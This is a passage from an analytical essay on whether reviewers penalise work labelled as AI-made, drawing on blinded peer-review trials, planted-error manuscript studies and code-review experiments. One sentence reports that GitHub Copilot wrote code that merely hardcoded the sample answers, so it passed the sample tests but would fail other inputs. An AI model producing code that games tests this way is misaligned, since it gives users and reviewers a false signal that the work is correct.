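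Economists call unequal treatment that comes from distaste *taste-based discrimination*. *Statistical discrimination* comes from beliefs, which economists have usually assumed are accurate. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) adds a category for discrimination that comes from false beliefs. It shows that many combinations of belief and distaste produce the same observed discrimination. Data on which people or papers were actually good can sometimes rule out the explanation that evaluators had accurate beliefs and no distaste, but cannot show how much of the remaining discrimination comes from distaste and how much from false beliefs. An analyst who assumes that beliefs are accurate will attribute the effects of false beliefs to distaste.

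Researchers often assume that the beliefs behind discrimination are accurate. Bohren and colleagues reviewed discrimination research in ten economics journals from 1990 to 2018 and found that 61.9% of the papers distinguished taste-based from statistical motives. Only 6.7% included inaccurate beliefs in their analysis.

False beliefs about AI papers could arise in several ways. People tend to exaggerate traits that set a group apart, so a reviewer who has heard about fabricated references may overestimate how many AI papers contain them. A reviewer may also lack information. Bohren and colleagues give the example of an employer who judges two populations correctly but doesn't know that one group's applicants are a select few. A reviewer who has read many poor AI papers online could make the same mistake at a venue that screens AI submissions before review. Beliefs also go out of date when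 new AI systems make fewer errors than old ones. Reviewers may never learn they were wrong, since few people replicate a rejected paper and tell the reviewers what they found.

The venue's next step depends on the cause of the penalty. Accurate figures might be enough to correct a false belief, but if reviewers dislike the source, the venue may need to hide the label.

### Measuring the excess discount

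Asking reviewers what they believe is the most direct way to separate false belief from distaste. Before reviewers read anything, experimenters can ask them how many of 100 AI papers at the venue have a correct main result. After each paper, experimenters can ask how likely it is to be correct. If a reviewer thinks two papers are equally likely to be correct but scores the AI paper lower, beliefs about correctness don't explain the difference. Checking whether those beliefs are accurate also requires the true error rates.

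Reviewers may report beliefs that justify the scores they wanted to give, and paying them for accuracy can discourage this. Experimenters could later establish whether the paper is correct and pay $10 × [1 − (outcome − stated probability)²], where the outcome is 1 for a correct paper and 0 for a flawed one. A reviewer who cares only about the average payment earns most by stating their real belief. But the incentive is weak for small distortions. Someone who believes 0.69 and says 0.50 loses about 36 cents on average, which they may accept in order to mark down AI work. Payment also doesn't correct honest mistakes. If it shrinks the label gap, distaste or carelessness probably caused part of the gap, but the rest may still come from false beliefs.

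In a hiring experiment by Bohren and colleagues, participants acting as workers answered a series of questions. Participants acting as employers then saw 20 worker profiles, which listed country, age, gender and other details but not performance, and stated the highest wage they would pay each worker. The researchers picked one profile, and the employer hired that worker if the offer exceeded a random threshold. Employers earned more when the worker they hired had answered more questions correctly, so underbidding for a good worker out of dislike could cost them money. They still discriminated based on workers' characteristics, so the researchers also needed to measure employers' beliefs.

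Another method is to tell reviewers the true error rates, for example that replications confirmed half of a venue's AI papers. If the discount then falls to the level those rates justify, the excess came from not knowing them. If it doesn't, reviewers may dislike AI work, or they may keep a belief because it suits them, which Bohren and colleagues call a motivated factor. They may also reasonably doubt that a general figure applies to the paper they are reviewing.

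Experimenters can also vary how much evidence reviewers receive. With the stronger check described earlier, the reviewer who wrongly believes that 30% of AI papers are correct gives correct ones an average probability of 0.89 of being correct, against 0.94 for an accurate reviewer. The excess shrinks from 1.9 points to about 0.6, whereas a fixed penalty from dislike would stay at 1.9. Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2025), in *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination*, prove a general version of this for wages. Better information reduces the weight of employers' earlier misperceptions, which helps groups they had underrated and hurts groups they had overrated, but it narrows gaps between equally skilled groups only under certain conditions. Bohren and colleagues add that the extra evidence must be of the same kind, such as five reruns of the code instead of one, and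 not a new kind, such as the authors' CVs.

*Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* describes a model in which an outside analyst can learn whether discrimination comes from taste, correct beliefs or mistaken beliefs by tracking how it changes as people are evaluated repeatedly. A venue could similarly track how the label gap changes as an AI system builds up a record of replicated papers.

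A stricter test is to tell reviewers that a coin flip decided each paper's label. The label is then no evidence of whether the paper is correct, so any remaining gap in ratings between labels is unjustified. If reviewers understood and believed the announcement, the gap is probably due to dislike or habit. Finding no gap would be much weaker evidence that reviewers are unbiased, because they may guess what the experiment is about, and because those with false beliefs about AI papers would no longer have a reason to act on those beliefs.

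If reviewers must take the labels at face value, experimenters can compare the reviewers' scores with what Bayes' rule recommends. They need to know the true error rate of each source and how often correct and flawed papers pass a reviewer's check, which they can estimate from blind reviews. The AI error rate should come from genuine AI submissions to the venue, not from the share of flawed papers in the experiment, because experimenters choose that share and often put both labels on the same papers. The comparison also assumes that the label doesn't change how carefully people read. That is doubtful, because Nahar and colleagues found that readers hurried through "human" comments.

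### Two experiments at a neuroscience conference

Uchida combined blind scores, later outcomes and reviewers' predictions in two experiments at the annual Computational and Systems Neuroscience (Cosyne) conference. The source labels were authors' names, and Uchida tested whether reviewers favored senior researchers, well-known institutions or men.

The first experiment took place during review for the 2020 conference. Uchida randomly assigned 245 reviewers to see authors' names or not, and then sent each of 657 submissions to two reviewers who saw names and two who didn't. Reviewers scored a 300-word description and a two-page summary from 1 to 10, and never saw a full paper. They knew that the conference was using both kinds of review, but not that it was an experiment. These were the mean scores:

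| Applicant | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Not a student | 6.26 | 5.92 |
| Student | 5.73 | 5.74 |
| Top-20 institution | 6.41 | 6.12 |
| Lower-ranked institution | 5.62 | 5.59 |

Hiding names reduced the gap between students and others from 0.53 to 0.18 points (p = 0.07 after correction for multiple comparisons). The institution gap fell from about 0.8 to 0.5 points, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.18). Changes in the gender gaps were also too uncertain to interpret.

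Names hardly affected the scores of students or of applicants from lower-ranked institutions. The gaps widened because reviewers gave the other applicants about 0.3 points more when their names were shown. The named scores alone would have suggested a penalty on students, but comparing them with the blind scores points to a bonus for senior applicants. Nahar and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which human labels raised the ratings of flawed comments.

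The student bonus affected who was accepted. The conference accepted 61% of submissions, using both kinds of scores. If it had used only scores from reviewers who saw names, students would have been 12 percentage points less likely to be accepted than comparable applicants. With only blind scores, the difference would have been 1 point. The acceptance gap between institutions would have been almost the same either way, at 18 points with names visible and 17 with blind scores.

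If names had helped reviewers recognize better research, hiding them should have led to worse choices. Five years later, Uchida collected each submission's citations and publication status, which are only a proxy for correctness. Blind scores predicted citations as well as named scores, and the papers each set would have selected differed by no more than about five citations on average. Uchida concludes that accurate statistical discrimination cannot by itself explain the gaps. That seems right, although the test could miss a small benefit. In the Bayesian example, the sources' error rates differ by 30 points, yet seeing the label reduces the mean squared error of reviewers' beliefs only from 0.163 to 0.151.

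To find out what reviewers believed, Uchida ran a second experiment during review for the 2025 conference, which had 1,003 submissions. The conference had switched to blind review, so it asked its 328 reviewers to do two extra reviews with names shown, for $100. The 223 who did so covered 408 submissions. Reviewers predicted whether each paper would be published within five years and how many citations it would have. For the papers with names, they also rated how engaging a talk would be, how much the author would benefit from giving it, and how much the conference would benefit from having the authors there.

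Uchida then divided the gaps in the first experiment into parts, first comparing submissions with similar blind scores so that differences in content didn't count as discrimination. A single blind score is a poor guide to content, because two blind reviewers of the same paper agreed only weakly (a correlation of 0.23). Uchida therefore used each blind reviewer's score to correct for the noise in the other's.

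The next step compares the submissions' actual outcomes with reviewers' predictions. Student submissions received 0.5 fewer citations than comparable submissions by others, but reviewers predicted 5.1 fewer. In the second experiment, each extra predicted citation was associated with a score about 0.01 points higher. Accurate beliefs about citations therefore account for about 0.005 points of the student gap, and exaggerated beliefs for about 0.05. Uchida repeated this for the other outcomes and treated the remainder as unexplained. In the results below, negative numbers are reductions in the score of students or lower-ranked institutions, and brackets show 90% confidence intervals.

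| Part of the gap | Students | Lower-ranked institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the submission | −0.17 [−0.44, 0.05] | −0.54 [−1.02, −0.30] |
| Accurate beliefs about quality | 0.08 [−0.05, 0.26] | 0.00 [−0.14, 0.22] |
| Inaccurate beliefs about quality | −0.13 [−0.34, 0.04] | 0.06 [−0.19, 0.27] |
| Other objectives | −0.33 [−0.59, −0.07] | 0.25 [−0.07, 0.58] |
| Unexplained | 0.10 [−0.30, 0.54] | −0.49 [−0.95, 0.07] |
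| Total | −0.45 [−0.65, −0.24] | −0.73 [−0.96, −0.52] |

For students, the only part of the gap clearly different from zero is "other objectives", mostly the expectation that students would give less engaging talks. Uchida also attributes some of the gap to inaccurate beliefs about quality, but the interval for that estimate includes zero. If anything, student papers did slightly better than their blind scores suggested, and they were 8 percentage points more likely to be published than comparable papers. So accurate beliefs about quality don't justify the student gap.

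The expectation about talks is neither dislike nor a belief that the research is wrong. Reviewers of AI papers may have similar reasons. They might mark down an AI paper they fully believe because they would rather give the conference slot to a person who would benefit from it. Researchers who ask reviewers only about correctness would mistake this for prejudice, so they should also ask what else the reviewers were trying to achieve.

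Most of the institution gap reflects content, since blind reviewers also preferred submissions from top-20 institutions. Without the blind scores, Uchida would have attributed 0.19 points of it to accurate beliefs about quality, because papers from lower-ranked institutions received about 12 fewer citations. Among submissions with similar blind scores, the difference was only about 2 citations, and the part of the gap due to accurate beliefs fell to zero.

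Uchida attributes the remaining institution gap to unexplained causes such as animus. The evidence for this is weak because the unexplained part could be zero. So could the whole gap among submissions with similar content, which Uchida estimates at −0.19 points with an interval from −0.44 to 0.23. The unexplained part could also reflect objectives that nobody asked reviewers about. To separate the explained and unexplained parts, Uchida also assumes that reviewers in 2024 formed their predictions the same way as reviewers in 2019, and that those who volunteered for the extra reviews resembled the rest.

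The second experiment is also a reason to doubt that reviewers have a stable prejudice against lower-ranked institutions. Those institutions' disadvantage was about half a point larger when reviewers could not see names, the opposite of the pattern five years earlier. Reviewers did the named reviews last and voluntarily, so the two sets of scores are less comparable than in the first experiment. But a stable prejudice should have made the disadvantage larger with names shown in both experiments.

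## Planting known errors in manuscripts

Uchida had to use citations and publication as rough signs of quality, because nobody had checked which conference submissions were correct. Experimenters can avoid that problem by adding flaws to a submission on purpose, so that they know the flaws are there. Each added flaw is a *seeded error*, and the *clean version* is the same submission without the seeded errors.

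### Building the test

Experimenters start with a real or invented manuscript. A real paper comes with data, so someone can rerun the analysis and confirm that the clean version is correct. But its authors have to give permission, and some reviewers may recognize it. An invented paper avoids both problems and can be attributed to any source. It has no data, though, so its clean version is correct only in the sense that the methods it describes would support its conclusions.

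The next step is to write errors of different severity into the manuscript. Boudreau (2026) describes in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* how Baxt and colleagues (1998) put 10 major and 13 minor errors into a manuscript for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* about an invented trial of a migraine treatment. The fictional researchers chose each day's treatment by flipping a coin at midnight, measured pain on an unvalidated scale and drew conclusions that their statistics did not support. The manuscript also had misspelled drug names and outdated references.

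In a test of source bias, at least one planted error has to be serious enough to overturn the paper's main result. A reviewer who accepts a paper with three typos has made no mistake, because the paper is still correct. Small errors are useful mainly for measuring how closely reviewers read.

Experts who know where the changes are should confirm that each one is an error, rate its severity, and check that a reviewer could find it from the manuscript alone. They should search the clean version just as carefully for unplanted errors.

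Researchers then randomly choose which version each reviewer receives and which source label, if any, it carries. Each reviewer gets only one version, because anyone who saw both would notice what had changed.

When the reports come back, experimenters record the recommendations and ratings, and count how many seeded errors each reviewer mentioned. The people counting must not know which label the reviewer saw. As Boudreau points out, the count is a lower bound on the errors a reviewer noticed, because a reviewer may notice an error without reporting it. Experimenters need both the scores and the error counts because a label can lower a score by making reviewers find more errors, or by making them rate the paper more harshly even when they find the same errors as other reviewers.

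### Verdicts that changed while error counts did not

Three trials at medical journals followed most of these steps. *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers* (Godlee, Gale and Martyn, 1998) tested whether reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, worked differently when they could not see the authors' names. Okike and colleagues (2016) tested the effect of famous names at *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*. Emerson and colleagues (2010) varied the paper's result instead of its source.

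| Trial | Difference between the copies | Reports | Seeded errors reported per review | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | Authors' names shown or hidden | 221 | About 2 of 8 in every group | Odds of recommending rejection about half as high with names hidden |
| Okike and colleagues | Famous names shown or hidden | 119 | Fewer than 1 of 5 in both groups | Accept: 87% with names, 68% without |
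| Emerson and colleagues | Positive or null result | 210 | 0.41 with a positive result, 0.85 with a null result | Accept: 97.3% with a positive result, 80.0% with a null result |

Godlee and colleagues used a paper on cognitive impairment and death among older people that the *BMJ* had recently accepted. With the authors' consent, editors inserted eight weaknesses in its design, analysis and interpretation. The researchers randomly assigned 420 reviewers to five groups. Four groups covered every combination of whether reviewers saw the authors' names and whether they signed their reports. The fifth group reviewed the paper in the journal's usual way, with names shown and reports unsigned, and did not know that a study was under way.

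An editor and an epidemiologist, who did not know which group each reviewer was in, checked which weaknesses each report mentioned. Reviewers mentioned an average of 1.7 to 2.1 weaknesses, depending on the group. Only 10% mentioned four or more, and 16% mentioned none. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a detectable difference.

Reviewers who could not see the authors' names were less likely to recommend rejection, with an odds ratio of 0.5. If half of the reviewers who saw the names had recommended rejection, that ratio would mean that a third of the others did. The evidence is borderline, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 1.0, and 1.0 would mean no effect. Of the 90 reviewers in the blinded groups, 23 correctly named the authors in their reports. When the researchers left them out, the odds ratio fell to about 0.3. That estimate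 is less trustworthy than it looks, because people who recognize a paper may also know the subject better and judge it differently.

So the names seem to have made reviewers harsher toward a paper with known weaknesses, without helping them find more of those weaknesses. The reviewers may have taken the same weaknesses more seriously, or objected to things the editors hadn't planted. Boudreau similarly points out that error counts leave out most of what a reviewer judges, such as whether an argument is plausible and the evidence is strong enough.

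In the Okike trial, names had the opposite effect. The researchers invented a study of communication and safety in surgery and put five errors in it. The journal already let authors choose whether reviewers would see their names, so neither format would have seemed odd. According to Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016), 62 reviewers saw the names of well-known surgeons on the paper and 57 saw no names. The reviewers who saw the names gave higher ratings in all eight categories, usually by about one point out of ten, and significantly so in seven. They rated the methods higher although both groups had read the same methods section.

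The gap in recommendations is 19 percentage points, but because the groups are so small, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 33 points. Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016) reports that the researchers cautioned that they had studied one orthopaedic journal and that other journals and fields might differ.

MedPath's *Testing for the Presence of Authorship Bias in Peer Review*, a registry entry for the trial, lists three hypotheses, one of which is that reviewers would read the work of prominent authors less critically and so miss more errors. Reviewers in the two groups found about the same number of errors, so the trial did not support this hypothesis. The famous names seem to have raised reviewers' opinion of the paper in some other way.

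That could still be reasonable, because reviewers who catch fewer than one in five errors have good reason to consider the authors' record. But Okike and colleagues did not measure how often prominent surgeons are wrong, so we can't tell how much of the 19-point gap is warranted.

The trial also had no group that saw the name of an unknown or distrusted author. Boudreau describes a later experiment that included one. Huber and colleagues (2022) invited more than 3,300 people to review an economics manuscript by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and a little-known, early-career colleague. Among those who sent in a review, 58.8% recommended acceptance or minor revision when they saw Smith's name, 23.6% when they saw no name and 9.9% when they saw the colleague's name. But nobody had established whether the manuscript was correct, so the experiment does not show which group judged it most accurately.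 People's willingness to review also depended on which name they saw, so the three groups of reviewers may not have been alike.

### When reviewers report more errors

Emerson and colleagues sent each of 238 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of an invented clinical trial. The versions were identical, including the planted errors, except that the treatment worked in one and made no difference in the other. Reviewers who read the null result reported about twice as many errors as those who read the positive result, and were less likely to recommend publication. They also rated the methods section lower, giving it 7.53 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.24. Seth Leopold presented the findings at a congress on peer review, which Science News covered in *Journal bias*.

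The source stayed the same, so the trial is no evidence about source bias, but it does show that error counts can change even when most reviewers find one error or none. That makes the lack of change in the Okike trial somewhat more informative. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, a trial of that size had roughly an 85% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 0.41 and 0.85, but only about a 30% chance of detecting a difference half as large. Famous names may therefore have made reviewers slightly less careful without the trial detecting it.

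An earlier experiment found an effect in the same direction as Emerson's. Mahoney (1977) sent behavioral scientists versions of one paper with different results but the same planted contradiction. According to Boudreau, about 31% of reviewers noticed the contradiction when the results supported the paper's hypothesis, and about 71% did when the results went against it. But Mahoney had only 67 reviews across five versions, so chance differences between reviewers could explain much of this gap.

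Reviewers may reject papers with unwelcome results because they read them more carefully and find more errors, or they may list more errors because they have already decided to reject. A reviewer who has decided to recommend rejection needs reasons and will list every fault, while one who is happy with a paper may let a small slip pass. Random assignment shows that the null result caused both the extra criticism and the lower acceptance rate, but not which of the two came first. Experimenters could test the two explanations by asking half the reviewers to list all errors before they learn the result or the source, and only then to give a recommendation.

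### Why every test needs a clean version

Every copy in these three trials contained errors, so none of the trials can show a penalty on correct work. Two of them varied the source, and these estimate D0, the label gap among flawed submissions, but not D1, the label gap among correct ones.

Suppose reviewers accept a flawed paper 68% of the time when it has no label and 49% of the time when it has an AI label. The label may have helped them notice the flaw, or it may have made them just as much less likely to accept a sound paper. To find out, the experimenters would also have to send out a version without the flaw, with and without the label.

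Boudreau suggests something close to this for the Baxt experiment, which had no comparison group. The researchers could have varied the number of errors, or sent some reviewers a copy with none, to see how the errors affected acceptance. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, used flawed and correct versions of a paper to test whether reviewers stick to their first score after authors fix a problem. One group saw the flawed version and then the corrected one, while the other saw only the correct version. Adding randomly assigned source labels to the first round of reviews would turn that design into a test of the conditional label gap.

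A clean version also makes the error counts easier to interpret. Some reviewers complain about randomization in nearly every paper, so they will get credit for finding a planted randomization error. Suppose 30% of blind reviewers criticize the randomization when it is flawed and 10% do so when it is sound, and that with an AI label these figures are 40% and 20%. The labeled reviewers are mostly just readier to complain, and by the d′ measure described earlier they are slightly worse at telling the two versions apart (0.59 instead of 0.76). An experiment with only flawed papers would show just the rise from 30% to 40%, and the label would seem to have helped.

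With two versions and three labels (AI, human and none), each manuscript needs six groups of reviewers. Several manuscripts would be better than one, because results from a single manuscript may depend on its topic or on how well its errors were hidden. Godlee et al. and Okike et al. each used only one, so their results may have this problem.

Experimenters also need to avoid manuscripts that nearly every reviewer accepts. In the Emerson trial, 97.3% of reviewers recommended the flawed paper with a positive result. A correct version could hardly have been recommended more often, so a test using that paper could hardly detect whether a label made reviewers more generous toward correct work.

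### Errors that reviewers miss

Low detection rates are the main practical obstacle. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analyzed a trial in which 607 *BMJ* reviewers received three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. On the first paper, before any training, they found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors. In Baxt's study, reviewers failed to report 68% of the major errors and 75% of the minor ones.

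A reviewer who misses the decisive error will score the flawed version as if it were the clean one. Suppose reviewers who spot a flaw take three points off a paper's score, and those who miss it take off none. If only a quarter of reviewers spot it, the flawed and clean versions will differ by 0.75 points on average. A label that makes reviewers read more carefully will then also have a small effect, which an experimenter may mistake for no effect.

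Training reviewers does not solve this. In the *BMJ* trial, reviewers who had taken a short course found 3.14 or 2.96 major errors in the second paper, depending on the type of course, while untrained reviewers found 2.13. Six months later, there was no longer evidence of a benefit. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, estimates that trained reviewers find 0.55 more errors, but rates the certainty of that figure as low because it comes from one trial. Trained reviewers also recommended rejection more often (92% and 84%, against 76% for untrained reviewers). All the papers were flawed, so it is impossible to tell whether training improved the reviewers' judgment or only made them stricter.

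Choosing better errors is more promising. Experimenters can test a long list of errors on blind reviewers and keep the serious ones that about half the reviewers find. Those errors leave room for a label to raise or lower the detection rate.

Reviewers who miss most of the errors can still reach the right verdict, since one serious flaw is enough to reject a paper. Only 15 of Baxt's 203 reviewers recommended acceptance. Okike's errors were much milder. Okike told Retraction Watch that the team had made them subtle to keep the paper's apparent quality high, and that reviewers may have been concentrating on larger issues than typos. If so, recommending acceptance may not have been a mistake, and we can learn little from the trial about how famous names affect the acceptance of seriously flawed research.

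### Planted errors and real ones

Unlike planted errors, real errors have usually survived their authors' own checks. They also tend to come with other signs of trouble, such as a vague methods section or numbers that shift between tables. A sound paper with one altered statistic has none of these signs, so a reviewer who relies on them will do worse in the experiment than in ordinary work. Other planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones because they describe methods few real trials use, such as assigning treatments by a coin flip at midnight.

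The type of error planted also affects how useful a label appears. A reviewer who sees an AI label may check the references, having heard that AI systems invent them. The label will then seem to improve reviewing if the experimenters planted a made-up citation, but it may seem useless or even distracting if they planted a subtle problem with the control group. The planted errors should therefore match the mistakes that the source actually makes, in roughly the proportions found in audits of real submissions. The same applies to bugs planted in code.

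The clean version may also contain errors that nobody planted. A previously accepted paper is a natural starting point, but acceptance is weak evidence that a paper is correct if reviewers miss three quarters of the weaknesses in the papers they read. Suppose two of an experiment's ten "clean" papers have a serious hidden flaw. If the AI label lowers the scores of flawed papers by two points and doesn't affect the scores of correct ones, the experimenters will record an average penalty of 0.4 points on supposedly correct work, when the true penalty on correct work is zero.

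Reviewers' reports can help find such papers. If several reviewers object to the same unplanted problem, experts who don't know which label those reviewers saw can examine it. If the objection is correct, the experimenters can move the paper to the flawed group. They should set this rule in advance, because otherwise they may be more willing to investigate papers whose results surprise them.

### Deceiving reviewers

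These experiments take up reviewers' time under false pretenses, and some present invented medical findings to doctors. Reviewers who knew which manuscript was a test would read it differently, so researchers have tried to get some form of consent without revealing too much. Two months before the Baxt manuscript went out, *Annals of Emergency Medicine* wrote to all its reviewers that it would assess their performance and that they could opt out. It did not say when or how the assessment would happen.

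Okike and colleagues took more precautions, according to MedPath. A university ethics committee approved the study, including its opt-out recruitment. The researchers chose team training in the operating room as the topic of the fake study because reviewers could not immediately adopt the training at their own hospitals. Once they had all the data, they told the reviewers which manuscript was fake. The surgeons named on it had agreed to the use of their names.

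The Publication Plan's *Does author prestige influence peer review?* (2016) describes the reviewers as having consented beforehand. This overstates their consent, because the system was opt-out and counted people who never read the message as willing. Asking reviewers to opt in would be more respectful, but the volunteers might be unusually conscientious, and they would be watching for the test.

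The researchers did not register the trial in advance because they feared that reviewers would come across the entry. Readers therefore have less assurance that the researchers chose their main outcome before seeing the data. A time-stamped plan that stays private until the trial ends would provide that assurance without alerting reviewers.

*The present and future of peer review* warns that informed consent is hard to obtain in such trials and that people may behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. Godlee and colleagues tested the second concern directly with their fifth group, whose members didn't know about the study. Reviewers in an otherwise identical group knew they were helping to study "ways of improving peer review". The two groups found similar numbers of errors. Neither group knew the errors were deliberate, so the comparison supports telling reviewers about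 a study in general terms, but not necessarily telling them what it is about.

An experiment with AI labels may also deceive reviewers about a manuscript's source, because if the same manuscript is given both labels, at least one is false. Researchers could reduce the harm by starting from real papers, with their authors' consent, so that the clean version contains genuine findings. They could also send every reviewer a list of the planted errors and the true source afterwards.

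## Labeled code with known bugs

Experimenters can plant errors in computer code more easily than in manuscripts. A bug can be a single wrong variable, and running the program shows whether it matters. Software projects also keep a history of their bugs, so the code just before a fix can serve as the flawed version and the code just after it as the clean one. The developer who fixed the bug has often also written a test, a short program that checks whether the code gives the right output. The test fails on the old version and passes on the new one, and anyone can run it in seconds.

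Source labels are just as easy to add. Developers usually submit their work for review as a *pull request*, a proposed change that someone must approve before it enters the project. The author attaches a short message, and one sentence in it can attribute the same code to a person, an AI system or both.

Ordinary review records don't control for correctness. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, found that developers adopted 56.5% of code suggestions from human reviewers but only 16.6% of those from AI reviewers. Over half of the AI suggestions they didn't adopt were either wrong or addressed a problem that the developers fixed another way. Much of the gap may therefore come from differences in the suggestions themselves rather than from bias against AI reviewers.

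Passing a test shows only that code works on the inputs tested, although failing one shows that the code is flawed if the test is right. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave participants an exercise about finding the path with the lowest total through a grid of numbers. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, had written code that just contained the answers to the sample grids. Such code can pass a test on the samples and fail on other grids.

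Tests of individual functions can also miss faults that appear only when the functions work together, and most tests don't measure readability, which reviewers often score. Experts should therefore read the code that passes, as they would the clean version of a manuscript. Reading a few snippets takes much less work than reading a venue's real submissions.

### Four snippets at Microsoft

In late 2025, Butler and colleagues asked 447 full-time software engineers at Microsoft to review the same four code snippets. Three came from earlier research on code review and had four, two and two seeded errors. The fourth, a tic-tac-toe program that an AI system wrote for the experiment, had no seeded errors.

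Each snippet had a fictional author, either a junior "Level 1" engineer or a senior "Principal" engineer. The message with the code ended with "AI was used to assist with code generation" or "No AI was used in generating the code." Authors and statements were randomly assigned to snippets, and every participating engineer saw each statement twice.

The engineers rated the code's quality, readability and security, and then the author's competence and laziness. The AI statement had no detectable effect on any of these ratings. The estimated effect on the competence rating was −0.034 (95% confidence interval −0.130 to 0.061), where one unit is about one standard deviation.

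The main analysis does not report label effects separately for correct and flawed code. It adjusts for differences in ratings between snippets but assumes that the AI statement affects all four equally. An appendix repeats the analysis without the tic-tac-toe program, leaving 1,341 reviews of the three snippets with seeded bugs. In these reviews, the AI statement changed the competence rating by −0.018 (p = 0.759) and the rating of the code by +0.019 (p = 0.734). These are estimates of D0, except that they compare the AI statement with a "no AI" statement instead of with blind review.

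There is no matching estimate of D1, but the published figures allow a rough one. If the result for all four snippets is about the average of the four separate results, the AI statement lowered the competence rating for the tic-tac-toe program by about 0.08. That estimate rests on a quarter of the reviews, so its margin of error is at least ±0.19, and the data are compatible with a drop of 0.27. An earlier study of code review found a competence penalty that Butler and colleagues convert to 0.28 in the same units. They can rule out a penalty of that size overall, but probably not for code without seeded bugs. Even a precise estimate would describe only one program, which may contain bugs that nobody planted.

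The engineers may also have overlooked the AI statement, which was one sentence in a short message. The researchers did not check whether people had read it, but some had. Among reviews with written feedback, 28 of 238 mentioned AI when the message said the author had used it, compared with 7 of 236 when it said the author hadn't. Participants also emailed their results to the study coordinator at a company that sells AI coding tools, which could have discouraged them from marking code down for AI use.

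Seniority did affect the ratings. Engineers rated identical code 0.148 higher when a principal engineer had supposedly written it, and rated the author's competence 0.178 higher. Both differences remained significant for the three snippets with seeded bugs. Reviewers may have been too generous to senior authors of flawed code, much as readers in Nahar and colleagues' experiment were to human authors of fallacies, or too hard on junior authors. No group reviewed the code without a job title, so the ratings can't show which. Part of the difference may also be justified if principal engineers make fewer mistakes that reviewers cannot see.

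Butler and colleagues used this result to estimate how much of a gap in real reviews comes from the label. In more than two million code reviews at Google, senior engineers had 62% lower odds of heavy pushback than junior ones, after adjustment for tenure and properties of the change. By a standard conversion, that is a difference of about 0.53 standard deviations. Dividing 0.178 by 0.53 suggests that a third of the gap could come from reviewers treating identical code differently, and the rest from differences in the code or the tasks.

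They call this an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it may be less accurate than that, because it divides a rating of competence by a measure of pushback. The closest measure of pushback in their own experiment was the number of comments reviewers left, and seniority did not affect that number.

### Accepting correct and incorrect revisions

Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, came closer to measuring both conditional label gaps. They asked 385 developers to review a code change that included a proposed revision, which the developers could accept or reject. They varied whether the revision was correct, whether the code was simple or complex, and whether the label attributed the revision to a human or an AI system.

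The researchers counted two kinds of mistake. *Over-compliance* means accepting an incorrect revision, and *under-compliance* means rejecting a correct one. If developers were prejudiced against AI revisions, they would reject more correct ones when they saw the AI label. If the label made them check more carefully, they would accept fewer incorrect ones. Singh and colleagues found no statistically supported effect of the label on review outcomes. Developers accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex, but there was no clear evidence that this depended on the label.

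This is better evidence against a large penalty than the Microsoft result, because the analysis accounts for whether each revision was correct. But the analysis could have missed a moderate penalty. If each developer judged one revision and half the revisions were correct, only about 96 developers judged a correct revision under each label. The difference in acceptance rates between the labels would then have a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points.

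Developers say they are stricter than this. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 61.1% said they required more evidence to approve AI-authored pull requests than human-authored ones. If some doubt remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-authored change, and 19.4% said they would block a human-authored one.

The survey and experimental results may both be accurate. Survey respondents were thinking of AI-authored changes in general, which may contain more errors or come with less explanation, while Singh and colleagues varied the label separately from the correctness of the code. People may also overestimate how much their behavior changes.

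### Studies that found a penalty

The competence penalty mentioned earlier comes from Gai, Hou and Tu (2025), who studied code review at a large Chinese technology company. According to Butler and colleagues, reviewers there rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent, a difference of 0.31 standard deviations. The penalty was 0.46 standard deviations among reviewers who had not adopted AI tools and 0.02 among those who had.

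In an earlier study, Huang and colleagues (2020) had 37 students review code changes labeled as the work of a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted machine-labeled changes less often, although Rahman and colleagues describe the association as small. The students also acknowledged a bias against machines about three times as large as their gender bias. The machine-labeled changes were attributed to an automated repair tool from before LLM coding assistants.

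| Study | Reviewers | What the label indicated | What they judged | Effect of the AI or machine label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 37 students | A machine wrote the change | The change | Lower acceptance |
| Gai and colleagues | Engineers at a Chinese company, 41% of them AI adopters | An engineer used AI | The author | 9% lower competence ratings |
| Butler and colleagues | 447 Microsoft engineers, 97.8% of them AI users | An engineer used AI | The code and the author | None detected |
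| Singh and colleagues | 385 developers | An AI system proposed the revision | The revision | None detected |

Butler and colleagues argue that the penalty disappears where AI use is normal. The difference between adopters and non-adopters in China supports this, but nobody randomly assigned engineers to adopt AI. Engineers who distrust it are less likely to start using it, and they might still distrust it if their employer required them to use it. The two companies also differ in many other ways.

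The wording of the label might matter too. The statement at Microsoft left a human engineer responsible for the code, whereas Huang's label removed the human author. Reviewers seem to care who is responsible. In the Rahman survey, 29.3% of respondents chose unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-authored change, about twice the share for human changes. But the AI label in Singh's experiment also named no human author, and it had no detectable effect. To measure the effect of wording, experimenters would have to test both kinds of label on the same population.

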